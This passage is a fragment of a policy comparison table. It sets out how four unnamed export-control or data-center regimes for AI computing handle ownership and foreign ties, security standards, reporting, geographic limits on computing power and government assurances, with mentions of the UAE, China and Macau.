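|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and foreign ties | Undisclosed | Not stated | Present in part: no military users or listed parties | Present in part: checks on who owns customers, and a headquarters test in five countries |
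| Security standards | Undisclosed, apart from possible inspections | Present, but details not published | Present, but only as a description of physical security | Not stated |
| Reporting | Present: disclosure of operations and business activities | Present, but details not published | Present at the application stage; no regular reports by the data center | Present: suppliers report sales to American companies in five countries |
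| Geographic limits on computing power | Undisclosed; the reported size levels were not caps | Not stated, apart from a limit on chips for each company | Absent for data centers; exporters have a limit on sales to China and Macau | Not stated; licence requirements depend on the country |
| Government assurances | Present for the largest installations | Not stated, apart from the UAE's reported duty to invest | Absent | Not stated |
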